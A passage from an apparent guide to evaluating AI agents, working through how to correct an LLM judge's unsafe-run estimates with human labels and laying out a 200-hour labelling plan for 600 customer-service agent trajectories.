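To find the margin of error, we need to know how often the judge and the people disagree. They disagree on 11% of the 200 runs: people alone say "unsafe" on 8%, and the judge alone on 3%. The variance of the difference between their labels is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The variance of the judge's own labels is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The 95% margin is therefore

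1.96 × √(0.16/2,000 + 0.1075/200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20% | ±1.8 points |
| People alone | 26% | ±6.1 points |
| Judge corrected by people | 25% | ±4.9 points |

The margin of error from the judge alone is the smallest because it does not account for the judge's bias. The combined method is as precise as using about 310 human labels alone, so adding the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about 110.

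A poor judge can make the margin wider than it would be with the human labels alone. If the judge disagreed with people on 25% of runs instead of 11%, with the same five-point bias, the margin would be 7.1 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight between 0, which ignores it, and 1, which gives the original method. At 11% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.69, for an estimate of 25.3% and a margin of 4.5 points. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) separately evaluated the original method and found that its intervals were valid, unlike those from an older approach.

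The 200 human-labelled runs must be a random sample, or a sample with known weights, and the judge's model and prompt must stay the same. If the judge's errors differ between agents, each agent needs its own correction, and dividing 200 human labels among six agents leaves only about 33 for each.

The method's main limitation is that it corrects the judge towards the views of the people who supplied the labels. If a more representative pool would have called 32% of the runs unsafe, the corrected estimate would still be 25%. The margin of error also omits the annotator term in the variance formula. If three people labelled all 200 runs and their strictness had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for a wider population of annotators would be about 12 points, not 4.9.

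### A plan for 600 trajectories

Suppose a team has 200 hours to label 600 runs by six customer-service agents that each attempted the same 100 tasks. If one reading takes 14 minutes, as in OSReward, three readings of every run would take 420 hours. The team can save time by treating factual, policy and value-laden labels differently. The other times in this plan are assumptions.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
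|---|---|---|
| Review the answer keys | 100 keys, 10 minutes each | 17 |
| Pilot the policy guideline | 30 spare runs, 3 readings each | 21 |
| Policy labels for a random half of the tasks | 300 readings | 70 |
| Policy labels for suspicious runs in the other half | 60 readings | 14 |
| Independent second labels | 120 readings | 28 |
| Third labels where two people disagree | About 30 readings | 7 |
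| Severity labels | 60 summaries and 600 short ratings | 40 |
| **Total** | | **197** |

For *factual labels*, such as whether the right booking was cancelled, a program checks all 600 runs. Someone who did not write the answer keys reviews them first, because one wrong key affects the scores of all six agents. The policy annotators also answer the factual question for each run they read. This adds little work and tests the program on both the runs it passed and the runs it failed.

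For *policy labels*, the team recruits three people who have handled refunds and three agent researchers, none of whom wrote the benchmark. All six follow one prescriptive guideline, and the airline settles unclear clauses during the pilot. The team then publishes its rules, including the 70% threshold for confirming violations, before the main labelling starts.

An LLM judge labels all 600 runs for policy compliance. Human annotators label all six agents' runs on 50 randomly chosen tasks. The same person reads all six runs on a task, without knowing which agent produced them, so differences in strictness between annotators largely cancel when the team compares agents.

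In the other 50 tasks, people also label every run where the judge's verdict conflicts with the program's. Suppose the verdicts conflict in 120 of the 600 runs, 20 per agent, and half of these runs are already in the random sample. People then label all 120, with a weight of 1 each, and 240 of the other 480, with a weight of 2 each, so the weights add up to 600. The team uses the human labels for the 120 runs with conflicting verdicts and the corrected judge for the rest.

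If the judge and people disagree on 31% of the suspicious runs and 6% of the others, the margin of error for each agent's violation rate is about 4.3 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two agents is about 6 points, so the plan cannot rank agents whose rates are closer than that. These margins apply only to the 100 tasks in the benchmark, and only if the human labels are correct.

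The team assigns second labels to 120 randomly chosen runs, 20 per agent, and pairs the annotators at random. About 72 pairs will combine a refund worker with a researcher, and about 48 will come from the same group, so the team can look for a large difference between the groups. The main score uses everyone's first labels. The third labels show how much the score would change if the team settled disputes by majority vote.

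For *value-laden labels*, such as how serious a side effect was, the team randomly selects ten runs with side effects per agent, 60 in total. Thirty customers with varied experience each rate 20 of these runs, so each run gets ten ratings. The customers use their own judgement and answer a few factual control questions. To save time, they read a short summary instead of the full run. A second person checks each summary, because its wording could influence the ratings. The team publishes the distribution of ratings for each run. It does not replace the customers with an LLM, because 60 runs are probably too few to justify doing so.

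With about 250 hours instead of 200, people could read all 600 runs once, and the policy score would no longer need the LLM judge.
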